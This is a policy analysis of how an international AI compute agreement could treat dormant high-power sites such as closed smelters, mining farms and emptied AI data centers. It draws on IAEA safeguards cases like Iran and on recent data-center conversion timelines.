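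Since then inspectors have seen almost nothing except the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which they visited at the start of June and again in September. Iran gave them no access to any facility in the quarter between those visits, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) that at the Board's November meeting the same four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". They also cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle now prevents a return to the bombed sites.

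Iran wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks had made ordinary safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable," and it also invoked its essential security. The security argument deserves some weight, since a state under attack has reason to worry about who might learn what is left of its facilities. The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement is still in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Both can be partly right, because an attack may justify different arrangements for visits, which the Cairo agreement provided, without ending the duty to allow them.

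Of these facilities, the reactor at Khondab most closely resembles a dormant site, because it had never been loaded with fuel. Iran still has to give the IAEA information about it and let inspectors in. Inspectors were last there on 14 May 2025, a month before the June 2025 strikes. Iran has also kept them out of undamaged facilities, so their absence from Khondab has little to do with the rules for facilities that are empty or out of use. Of the thirteen facilities that the strikes did not damage, the IAEA had access only to the three units at Bushehr in the months before its June 2026 report.

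Satellites have partly made up for the missing visits. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council on 27 October that the agency had identified no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025. The IAEA also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA no longer knows where it is. Satellites can monitor a building much more easily than they can track something small enough to move by truck, such as enriched uranium or AI accelerators.

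The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows that a declaration is of little use without details such as the facility's location. Iran has declared that the plant exists, and the IAEA had planned its first visit for June 2025, but the attacks prevented it. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, so it cannot confirm Iran's statement that the plant was attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes this concern from a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. In February 2021, Iran had also stopped applying a rule that requires states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. A list of dormant AI sites would need to include their coordinates from the first day.

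Enforcement has been slow. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, over earlier failures to explain undeclared material and activities. Hoping that Iran would cooperate, the Board did not report the breach to the Security Council at five meetings, then reported it in September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. In November the IAEA was still asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, as AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

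Iran is an extreme case because it is at war, was already in breach, and stopped applying its additional protocol in 2021. It is still legally required to admit inspectors, but very few inspections have taken place. An AI agreement that relied on visits to idle sites would face the same problem if a party refused them, although the refusal would at least be a clear breach.

### Closed plants in European and British rules

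The European Union is making its rules for closed plants more detailed. Operators there report to the European Commission under Euratom, the EU's nuclear treaty, in addition to following the IAEA's safeguards. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) approved a draft regulation to replace the 2005 rules. The draft treats a facility as a nuclear installation from the planning stage until its decommissioning has been confirmed.

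The draft treats an installation as closed down only after verification that operations have stopped and the material has been removed. It also includes the list of essential equipment in the binding safeguards conditions that the Commission sets for each major installation. Commission inspectors must send their first comments, including any on essential equipment, within six months after an operator declares an installation's technical details. The operator can therefore learn early what equipment it will eventually have to remove.

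The draft sets light reporting requirements for dismantling. Operators declare their decommissioning plan after adopting it, then file a monthly report only if something has changed that month.

The draft also generally exempts a closed-down installation from the yearly description of sites if it used less than one effective kilogram of material. The exemption doesn't cover places that had hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, or that did sensitive work such as enrichment or reprocessing. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt ordinary idle sites below a certain size, and either set a lower threshold for former AI data centers or exempt none of them.

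Uranium mines also count as installations under the Euratom draft until somebody confirms that they are decommissioned. This gives them a formal exit, which the IAEA's additional protocol lacks, although the draft does not require an essential equipment list for them. Britain has left Euratom, and the UK Government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft laid before Parliament, would instead delete the part of the existing British regulations that deals with ores.

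The British draft closely follows the IAEA's phases for nuclear facilities, and operators would state on a form which phase a facility is in. The draft would replace "decommissioned" with "decommissioned for safeguards purposes," which should reduce confusion with the end of radiation controls. It also adds two conditions to the existing test for the final status: operations must have stopped permanently, and the nuclear material must be gone.

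The British provision most useful for an AI agreement covers facilities that change purpose. An operator would have to send preliminary design information to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, as soon as it decided on the change. It would then have to send final designs at least 200 days before conversion started, and a description of the completed facility at least 200 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a similar rule, the owner of an idle smelter would have to give notice as soon as it decided to convert the site. This would help only if conversion took long enough for other states to act on the warning.

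### The missing cases

Yongbyon, Palisades and Iran are well known because a deal collapsed, an owner changed its plans or a war began. Plants that close as intended attract little attention, so these famous cases don't show how often closed facilities return to use. There have been more than 200 permanent closures and only a handful of restarts, which suggests that restarts are rare. But many of those plants closed because they were old, and their owners had little reason to reopen them. Idle sites with a large electrical connection may be more likely to return to use, since developers of AI data centers are already looking for them.

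These cases also include no example of a state secretly restarting an emptied plant while inspectors still had access to it, which is what visits to closed-down facilities are meant to catch. The visits may have deterred states from trying. It is also possible that hardly any state wanted to, because a plant that inspectors already know about is a poor place to hide a weapons programme.

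## Three answers to whether a dormant site should stay declared

An agreement on AI computing could treat dormant powered sites in at least three ways. Under *full listing*, a site would stay on the declared list until somebody removed or disabled the equipment that makes it useful, as the IAEA requires for reactors. Under a *chips-only* rule, states would declare accelerators and the places that hold them, and a site with no accelerators would come off the list. Under a *graded list*, states would keep former AI data centers fully declared and file a short entry for other large dormant sites.

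Researchers have published detailed proposals for chips-only rules. The case for full listing or a graded list has to come from IAEA practice. Some published arguments about chips and working data centers support that case, but they are not about idle sites.

### Full listing until the equipment is gone

An operator could easily remove the chips from a data center before an inspection and truck chips back in afterwards, since the transformers, cooling and cabling would still be there. The IAEA faces the same problem at emptied reactors, and it judges them by what the remaining equipment can do rather than by what the owner intends.

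Listing a site also gives inspectors a baseline. They can compare the site with photographs and drawings from an earlier visit and see at once that a transformer or a row of chillers is new. On a first visit to an unlisted smelter, they can't easily tell whether the cooling plant arrived last month or ten years ago.

Listing a dormant site would also let inspectors visit it without first having grounds for suspicion. Baker and colleagues include inspections for hidden AI clusters among their supplementary ways to verify an agreement, but they suggest that satellite images or open sources could first identify the suspect sites.

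The most persuasive argument for full listing is that a state could hide chips before the agreement begins and later run them at a dormant site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Many of these probably sit in small, ordinary data centers. But at about 1,000 watts per chip, a state secretly running even a tenth of them together would need about 100 MW at one place. A new power connection of that size can take years, and an idle smelter may already have one. If the agreement covered every working AI data center but no idle smelters, a smelter would be a natural place for a hidden cluster.

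Koopmanschap and Barten do not draw this conclusion. Their guiding principle is that any capacity large enough to break an agreement should be under control, and by capacity they mean chips. Extending the principle to the buildings and substations of a dormant site would be a new step that needs its own defence.

One objection is that a state planning to cheat would avoid listed sites. The list would still be useful, because the state would have to build a new power connection or take power from a working factory, and both are slower or more expensive than reusing an idle site. But the list's value would be hard to demonstrate, because inspectors might visit empty smelters for twenty years and find nothing, and nobody would know whether the visits had deterred anyone. The IAEA has the same difficulty with closed-down reactors.

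A more serious objection is that the owner of a smelter, unlike the operator of a reactor, never accepted safeguards as part of running the business. Full listing could keep an ordinary property under inspection for decades, or push its owner to end the inspections by dismantling useful equipment. The obvious item to remove is the grid connection, which may be the most valuable thing left on the site and the main reason a steelworks or battery factory would buy it.

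### Declaring only the chips and the places that hold them

A chips-only rule avoids this problem because it puts no duty on the smelter's owner until accelerators arrive. Its supporters can also point out that chips are much easier to account for than electricity. Baker and colleagues compare six resources that go into AI, including data, skilled people, electricity and water, by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. AI chips rate highly on both. Electricity has a large physical footprint, but it has so many other uses that they rate it as only somewhat specialised, and only in some cases. They conclude that verifiers can account for computing less intrusively than for the other resources.

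Their comparison is about measuring the use of each resource, not idle sites. The concern about intrusion still applies, because a register of large electrical connections would mostly collect information about businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Chip tracking may also make a list of sites unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, they argue, states need to search for hidden chips only when they join the agreement. After that, someone could fill a dormant smelter only with declared chips, which would go missing from their registered location, or with chips the initial search had missed. In both cases inspectors would have to find the chips, and the smelter would be one of many places they could be.

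They consider such tracking feasible because chip production has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Electrical transformers and industrial buildings have no comparable bottleneck.

The published schemes differ in what must be declared. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest, with a cut-off of 16 H100s, or about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Moving accelerators to an old smelter would therefore require notice even if the smelter had never been listed.

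Baker and colleagues set a higher threshold, under which organisations would declare their ownership and use of computing clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips. A registry of individual chips would be helpful but optional. They define a cluster as the computing equipment and an AI data center as a facility that hosts one or more clusters. By that definition, a building stops being an AI data center when its last cluster is removed, and its owner has nothing more to declare.

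Other schemes put the duties on companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that firms supplying large amounts of computing power, including those that supply only their own AI teams, keep records of its use, verify their customers and sometimes cut them off. The paper deliberately focuses on the legal entity that runs the data centers rather than on their physical locations. A dormant site has no customers and may have no such firm, so these duties would not cover it. The training notices that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes would not cover it either. The Board suggests verifying the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and where AI is deployed, but does not mention empty sites.

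Newer work has kept the focus on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production. The one they find without a registry is a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, though another survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes it as using chip registries too.

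*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that could be in place within about a year. These would show whether exported chips are still where they are allowed to be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for prohibited purposes. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same checks could help monitor future international agreements, but their immediate concern is American export controls. Those controls deal mainly with buyers who want to keep receiving chips, and a government hiding chips on its own territory would be harder to check.

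How well a chips-only rule would work depends partly on technology that is not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough for governance, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert views on hardware that rival states could use to verify each other range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

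These gaps matter less for a chips-only declaration, because the missing tools would mostly show what a chip is doing. Inspectors who only need to know where the chips are can count them and compare the count with a register.

Chips that already exist are the bigger weakness. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring new production is insufficient, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they become a small share of the total. They also expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding some. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined state might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. If the first search misses such a cluster, a register of declared chips will not reveal it.

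A survey of idle sites could help with that first search but need not become a permanent list. States could inspect large dormant sites once, when the agreement starts, and then rely on chip tracking. This would fit a chips-only rule well if the tracking worked.

A site list is also more useful if the agreement restricts where chips may be, as the draft treaty does, than if it caps the computing power someone owns. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors need only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters to verify an ownership cap. Under such a cap, a company could lawfully move its declared chips into an old smelter, and the smelter's history would be irrelevant.

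### A graded list

A graded list would require more paperwork for sites more closely connected with AI. Under nuclear safeguards, which are already graded, a state declares a reactor's design in detail but only a few facts about a uranium mine.

Former AI data centers would have the heavier duties. The state would keep a record of the building's layout and its cooling, network and electrical equipment, and let inspectors check them. It would also report where the chips went. Each chip in the site's last inventory should appear at another declared place or in a record of its destruction, so inspectors could check the site's file and the chip register against each other.

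Other dormant sites above a power threshold would have a short entry with six fields, shown here for an imaginary smelter:

| Field | What the owner reports | Imaginary smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, site boundary and the substation that supplies it | Coordinates and a map |
| Owner | The owner, the operator and the holder of the right to the grid connection | A metals company, which also holds the connection |
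| Usable megawatts | The power the site could draw now, and after any planned repairs | 80 MW now, 240 MW after replacing two transformers |
| State of equipment | Whether the transformers, switchgear, cooling and buildings work, need repair or have gone | One of three transformers works; no cooling for computers |
| Last use | What the site did and when it stopped | Aluminium, until March 2024 |
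| Date of last check | When somebody last confirmed the entry, and how | Site visit, June 2026 |

A declaration has to give the site's exact location, as the case of Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Governments may worry that a list of coordinates would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer this objection to declaring data centers by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A closed smelter is usually less sensitive, and it is too large to keep secret.

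The owner field has to cover more than the title to the land, because one company may own the buildings while another leases the site or has the right to draw power there. A change in any of these could be the earliest sign of a conversion, so it should trigger an update. Naming the operator would also link the entry to any records that computing providers keep under a scheme like the one Heim and colleagues propose.

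"Usable" megawatts are needed because the number on an old contract can mislead in either direction. The grid operator may have promised some of the capacity to another customer, or a minor repair may restore much of it. In the example, the smelter could support up to 80,000 H100s now and 240,000 after the repairs. The equipment field accounts for the difference and lists what else the site would need.

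The last use determines how strict the duties are, except that any past use for AI should keep a site in the stricter category. Otherwise, an owner might try to escape the full declaration by running a former AI data center as a cryptocurrency mine for a few months and then calling it an idle mine. The list includes the date of the last check so that readers can see when nobody has confirmed an entry for years.

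The owner would also have to give notice before accelerators arrived, much as in the draft British nuclear rules. It would tell its government when it decided to convert the site, or to sell or lease it for that purpose, and the government would tell the other parties. The 14 days' notice in the draft AI treaty could serve as a second warning just before the accelerators moved.

A state that meant to cheat would give no notice, but the presence of accelerators at the site would then be a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that if a host government fails to report a violation on its territory that it could reasonably be expected to notice, the failure may indicate complicity. They also recommend that verifiers respond to ambiguous evidence by first asking for clarification. Verifiers would know whom to ask if the site were listed.

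The threshold is the weakest part of this plan. A company could divide a 100 MW site among ten subsidiaries so that each stayed below a 20 MW limit. Counting power by connected site instead of by owner would prevent that.

A fixed threshold would also become less useful as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a 10 MW site could do what takes 90 MW today, even without better chips. Their treaty would restrict the research behind this trend. An agreement without such restrictions would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary businesses.

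### Which sites resemble a closed-down facility

The nuclear comparison fits some dormant sites much better than others. If AI accelerators replace nuclear material in the definition of a closed-down facility, only a former AI data center meets it.

| Site | Has it done what the agreement would limit? | Have accelerators left it? | Is the remaining equipment suited to AI? | Nearest nuclear comparison |
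|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied AI data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed-down facility |
| Idle mining farm | No | No | Partly | Industrial plant with some similar equipment |
| Shut smelter | No | No | Mainly the power supply | None that is close |
| Retired power plant | No | No | Mainly the power supply | Uranium mine |

The IAEA classes most reactors as "item facilities" because their nuclear material stays in separate, intact units. AI accelerators are also separate units, so inspectors can easily confirm that a data center hall is empty, as they can with a reactor.

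The IAEA's categories don't clearly cover a data center that has removed its old chips to make room for new ones and may be empty for several months. A shut-down facility still contains nuclear material, and a closed-down one has stopped operating for good. The data center would stay declared under full listing or a graded list, but under a chips-only rule it would drop off the register and return a few months later.

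Keeping a dormant site declared would require a different legal definition from those in the chip-centred proposals. A reactor counts as a nuclear facility even without fuel, whereas those proposals generally cover a building because of the chips inside it. An AI agreement would have to define a data center by its design or its history. History is probably easier to use, since the owner will already have declared the site while it was operating.

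A mining farm fits the comparison less closely. Its builders designed it for thousands of computers running day and night, so it has dense electrical wiring and some cooling. But it has never held accelerators, so there is no final inventory to check, and its own chips usually cannot run AI. Its nearest nuclear counterpart would be an industrial plant that has some suitable equipment but has never handled uranium or plutonium. The IAEA would not normally classify such a plant as a nuclear facility.

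Smelters and power plants are even further away, since neither was ever an AI site. A power plant is a little like a uranium mine because it supplied something that AI needs. A smelter only consumed electricity, and it resembles a data center mostly in the size of its electrical connection.

Listing smelters would also reverse the order used in nuclear safeguards. A reactor is listed before it is built and stays listed while it runs, so keeping it on the list after it closes continues an existing declaration. A smelter would be listed only when it closed. A working smelter with an identical connection would stay off the list, although its owner could stop production and install accelerators. Supporters of a list can fairly reply that stopping production is expensive and that workers and customers would notice. Even so, idleness alone does not make a site suitable for AI, and a list limited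 to idle sites would leave out much of the available power.

### The facts that would decide between them

IAEA practice is therefore a good reason to keep emptied AI data centers on a declared list. For mining farms, smelters and power plants, the choice depends on four practical questions that cannot be answered from the nuclear comparison.

- *Lead time:* How long does it take to get accelerators running at a dormant site? If the work takes a few weeks, other states may need to know about the site beforehand. If it takes two years, notice of the conversion might be enough.
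- *Exit condition:* Is there equipment that an owner could remove to make conversion slow, without ruining the site for other industries? If there isn't, full listing could last indefinitely.
- *Detection without a list:* Would chip tracking, satellites or electricity records reveal a conversion anyway? The more reliable they are, the stronger the case for a chips-only rule.
- *Burden:* How many sites would be above a sensible threshold, and how much work would each one create? Even a six-field entry could be too much if the list included tens of thousands of ordinary businesses.

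## How quickly a dormant site can be turned to AI

The fastest known conversion of an old industrial site to AI took about four months, according to the company that did it. Others have taken from seven months to nearly two years. The time depends more on how much a company has to build between the substation and the chips than on the size of the electrical connection, which explains little of the difference. An emptied AI data center needs very little built, while an old smelter or power plant needs almost everything.

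### What each kind of site keeps

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage, and cables carry the power to the building and the racks, the metal cabinets that hold the servers. Accelerators turn nearly all of this power into heat, so they need strong cooling. They also need off-site fibre-optic connections, and most commercial data centers have batteries and generators in case the grid fails.

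| Site | Connection and substation | Building | Cooling | Fibre | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied AI data center | Both, at the right size | Suitable | Suitable for similar chips | Yes | Usually |
| Mining farm | Both | Sheds or containers | Mostly fans | Often too little | Usually none |
| Smelter | Both, often very large | Long halls that rarely suit servers | None for computers | Varies | Little |
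| Power plant | Lines and switchgear for sending power out | Turbine hall that rarely suits servers | Often a water intake | Varies | Varies |

Even an emptied AI data center may not suit the next generation of chips. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, reports that Nvidia's racks need 130 kilowatts or more and that the company plans to ship racks of over 500 kilowatts by the end of 2027. A hall wired and cooled for the older racks could support fewer of the new ones without new equipment. An owner who reinstalled the older type of chip would not have this problem.

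Century Aluminum closed its smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022. Four years later the local power cooperative still maintained 482 MW of transmission capacity to the empty site, according to Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026). The site's buyer, TeraWulf, is a Bitcoin-mining company that has moved into AI data centers. The site also has fibre, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, but TeraWulf still has to build the data halls and a cooling system.

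Old coal plants offer a similar mixture. TeraWulf has leased one at Cayuga in New York State that came with high-capacity transmission lines, an industrial water intake and fibre, as its managers told investors in AllMind AI's *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transform Communities By Adaptive Reuse of Legacy Coal Infrastructure* recommends abandoned coal mines because many lie near power lines, roads and water, but it reports no known case of a data center company reusing one.

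### Drawing power and delivering it

A smelter's grid connection suits a data center because both use a great deal of power day and night. The Hawesville smelter drew about 480 MW continuously, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. But a training cluster's demand can rise or fall sharply within seconds when thousands of accelerators start or stop together, whereas a smelter's demand hardly changes.

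A power plant's grid connection is designed to send electricity to the grid, though the wires can also carry it back to the site. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, grants generators "capacity interconnection rights" to put a set amount of power into the grid at a set point. These rights don't allow the owner to take the same amount out. To draw power, the owner has to apply to the local utility as a customer, and engineers study whether the grid can serve the new load. Under PJM's rules, the owner of a retired generator also generally loses the rights to deliver power after a year unless it has applied to reuse them.

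There is a physical reason for treating the two separately. When a 500 MW plant closes, the surrounding area loses 500 MW of supply. If a 500 MW data center then opens on the same site, it adds 500 MW of demand, so the rest of the grid has to make up 1,000 MW. Lines fifty kilometres away may lack the capacity for this even if the lines at the site have enough.

Some owners plan to avoid the problem by generating power on the site. A large coal plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, closed in 2023. Its owners demolished the chimneys and announced in 2025 that they would build up to about 4,400 MW of gas-fired generation there to supply data centers. This is effectively a new power station, and it cannot power accelerators until it starts operating.

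Even a smelter's grid connection may not come with the right to use it. Century had bought electricity for Hawesville under an arrangement that applied only to it, so TeraWulf needed a new contract. TeraWulf signed one with the utilities on 20 March 2026, and state regulators later approved it, as The Energy Mag's *Kentucky Clears 482 MW AI Power Deal for TeraWulf's Anthropic Campus* reports. A declared list should therefore record both how much power a site may draw under its current contracts and how much its equipment could carry, because a government that wanted to convert a site in secret could presumably override the contracts but not the equipment's physical limits.

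### How much of a mining farm survives

A mining farm looks more like a data center than a smelter does, but to convert it to AI, its owner has to replace most of what is beyond the substation. Mining machines are cheap, and during an outage the owner loses only the coins they would have mined. Many farms therefore have no standard racks, batteries or generators, Smolaks notes, and some keep their machines outdoors with little more than shelter from the rain. An AI hall needs much denser wiring, pipes that bring coolant directly to the chips, and a fast network so that thousands of accelerators can work on one problem.

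According to Smolaks, the miners' two important assets are industrial land and plentiful cheap power. Some companies don't reuse their mining halls at all. Applied Digital, a mining company in North Dakota, had mines of more than 100 MW, but it designed its first AI data center as a new 100 MW building, with two separate utility feeds and 1.36 million litres of chilled water to keep the chips cool during an outage.

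Construction costs give a rough idea of how much an owner can reuse. Riot Platforms, another mining company, expected to spend $89.8 million, or about $3.6 million per megawatt, on fitting out existing buildings at Rockdale, Texas, for their first 25 MW of AI capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026). VanEck, an investment firm with a stake in Bitcoin and possibly in these companies, puts construction on undeveloped land at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt in *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026). By that comparison, reusing the mining buildings at Rockdale would save roughly two-thirds of the cost.

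At the Hawesville smelter, TeraWulf expects to pay $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt, not counting the servers. Building on an empty field would cost only slightly more. The smelter already has power lines, which save time more than money.

A cheating state could do less work than these companies. Their customers typically require a site to be available at least 99.99% of the time, according to Bizouati-Kennedy's *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (2026), so the builders install spare chillers and backup power. A cheating state could leave these out, because developers save a model's progress at intervals during training and can resume from the last save after an outage. It could also use older accelerators such as H100s, which come in versions that fans can cool. A stock of chips hidden before an agreement began would probably consist of older models anyway. A rough,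 secret conversion may therefore take less time than a commercial one.

### Conversions so far

Most companies report *IT power*, the power available to the servers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The table uses IT power except for Memphis, where the figure is estimated using a rough rule of 1,000 watts per H100. The starting dates mark the earliest clear steps on record, but the actual decisions came earlier.

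| Site | Earlier use | Starting date | First AI capacity | Working at last report | Contracted or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | Appliance factory | Spring 2024 | About 122 days later | About 100 MW, September 2024 | Expanded since |
| Denton, Texas | Mine | Construction, November 2024 | May 2025, or late 2025 | 262 MW, July 2026 | 282 MW in 2027 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Coal plant, then mine | First AI lease, December 2024 | July 2025 | 102 MW, July 2026 | 438 MW |
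| Marble, North Carolina | Mine | Announcement, June 2024 | By March 2026 | 65 MW, May 2026 | 65 MW |
| Rockdale, Texas | Smelter, then mine | Lease, January 2026 | January 2026 | 25 MW, June 2026 | 241 MW by June 2028 |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter | Sale, February 2026 | None yet | None | 401 MW in early 2028 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it took 122 days to set up 100,000 H100s at its Memphis site, a former Electrolux kitchen appliance factory. The building was large, empty and ready to use, and xAI was willing to spend heavily to save time. It is unclear how many of the chips were running by then.

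Converting an old factory is not always this fast. Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency mining company, bought a vacant one in Dalton, Georgia, in 2018, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) dates the first description of it as AI-ready to 2021. The site now supports 28 MW. Core Scientific had less reason to hurry before the AI boom.

Denton is the best-documented conversion, but the sources disagree about when the first accelerators ran. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), which draws on satellite images and company statements, dates the start of construction to November 2024 and the first 8 MW to the end of May 2025. That would be a lead time of seven months. But CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and is Core Scientific's tenant there, had received only "a few racks" by November 2025, according to internal messages described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000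 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). The May figure may have been for "billable" power, which a tenant might have to pay for before its chips arrive. If so, the lead time was about a year.

The last stage at Denton, installing the accelerators, was much faster than the rest. By the end of December 2025, the site had more than 16,000 accelerators, and workers brought over 2,000 of them online in one day. Once a hall has power, cooling and network cables, filling it takes weeks. An emptied AI data center already has all three, so it could be running again far sooner than any of the sites in the table. This is a strong practical reason for an agreement to set stricter rules for it than for a smelter.

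TeraWulf says it delivered the first AI hall at Lake Mariner in July 2025, about seven months after it signed the tenant, though it had started building before signing. By the end of September, the site had only 22.5 MW of AI capacity, alongside 245 MW of mining machines that were still running (TeraWulf, 2025).

Marble took longer. Core Scientific announced the conversion in June 2024, and two of the three halls were ready nearly 21 months later, with 37 MW for about 15,000 accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026). The first hall may have started operating somewhat earlier.

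At Rockdale, Riot is adapting old buildings for one AI tenant and constructing a new data center for another. The site has a 700 MW grid connection, a water supply and fibre, Bitcoin Magazine reports. The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW* (2026) notes that Riot announced a lease with the chip designer AMD on 16 January 2026 and delivered the first 5 MW that month. A hall can't be fitted out in two weeks, so Riot must have begun well before the announcement. The new data center, for the second tenant, will have a capacity of 191 MW. Riot announced that lease in August 2026 and expects to deliver the first half in December 2027, 16 months later, and the rest by June 2028 (Riot Platforms, 2026).

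Hawesville has a similar schedule. Big Rivers dates the transaction with Century to 2 February 2026. TeraWulf leased the planned data center to Anthropic in July and expects the first capacity in the second half of 2027, 17 to 23 months after the sale.

None of the mines at Lake Mariner and Rockdale was dormant when conversion began. Their owners had staff on site and equipment they knew worked. A mine that has stood empty for five years may have corroded switchgear and no workers who know the site, so it could take longer to convert than these did. Hawesville, which was empty for almost four years before its sale, will be a better test of how long a dormant site takes to convert.

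### Delays, and the difference between leased and working capacity

Ordinary problems such as bad weather can delay a conversion. At Denton, rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed work by about 60 days, which pushed completion back by several months, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025).

Other projects have waited for customers. Core Scientific negotiated with one large customer over its mines at Pecos, Texas, and Muskogee, Oklahoma, but the exclusivity period ended without a lease. VanEck quotes the company as saying that three other potential customers then showed interest. According to MarketBeat (2026), work at Pecos had already begun, and the company expected the site to be ready within 12 months.

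Permits and approvals can delay a site longer than weather can. In July 2026 the governor of New York paused new permits for data centers above 50 MW for a year, Bizouati-Kennedy reports. This could affect Cayuga, where TeraWulf had planned more than 130 MW for 2027. TeraWulf has also agreed to buy the Morgantown generating station in Maryland, but it doesn't expect any data center to operate there before 2030, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf's AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*.

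Announcements also make the industry look further along than it is. VanEck estimated in June 2026 that Bitcoin miners had built about 25% of the AI capacity they had leased. The figure is widely used, and Bizouati-Kennedy repeats it.

The companies' figures make this plausible as an average, but they vary widely. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf had 102 MW working in July and 336 MW under construction, so 23% was working. Including Hawesville's 401 MW lowers that share to 12%. Riot had delivered half of the 50 MW it had leased to AMD, but only 10% of its total after the August lease. Core Scientific had delivered all the capacity it had contracted to CoreWeave at Denton and Marble. VanEck expected the average to fall before it rose, because companies were signing leases faster than they could build.

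Most of the missing capacity belongs to recent contracts with delivery dates in 2027 and 2028, so these shares don't measure how often conversions fail. VanEck also estimates that the companies are about $50 billion short of their near-term construction needs. A government converting a site for itself would not need a tenant or a bank loan, and it could issue its own permits. It would still have to pour concrete, and it would have to hire builders without attracting attention.

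### What a 100 MW site could do in 90 days

The number of accelerators a site can run depends on its power, on how much goes to cooling and other overheads, and on how much each accelerator uses, including its share of the server:

Accelerators = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per accelerator)

At Hawesville, about 480 MW from the grid will support 401 MW of IT power, which gives an overhead factor of 1.2. At Marble, 37 MW supports about 15,000 accelerators of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type, or 2.47 kilowatts each. A 100 MW site with the same equipment could therefore run:

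100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 2.47 kW) ≈ 34,000 accelerators

The amount of training they could do is then:

Training compute = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's published peak speed for these accelerators is about 5 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit number format. *Utilisation* is the fraction of the peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Meta reported about 40% for its Llama 3.1 model in a 16-bit format, and 30% is a cautious assumption here. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the result is:

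34,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which was among the most capable models when it came out in July 2025. One converted smelter of moderate size could do about that much training in a little over three months. Developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which the site would exceed in less than six hours.

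A 16-bit format would halve the estimate. The power figure is probably a little high, because Marble's tenant may pay for more power than its chips draw. A lower figure would mean more accelerators. As a check, Epoch AI's figures for Denton imply a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second for 100 MW of site power, compared with the 1.7 × 10^20 estimated here.

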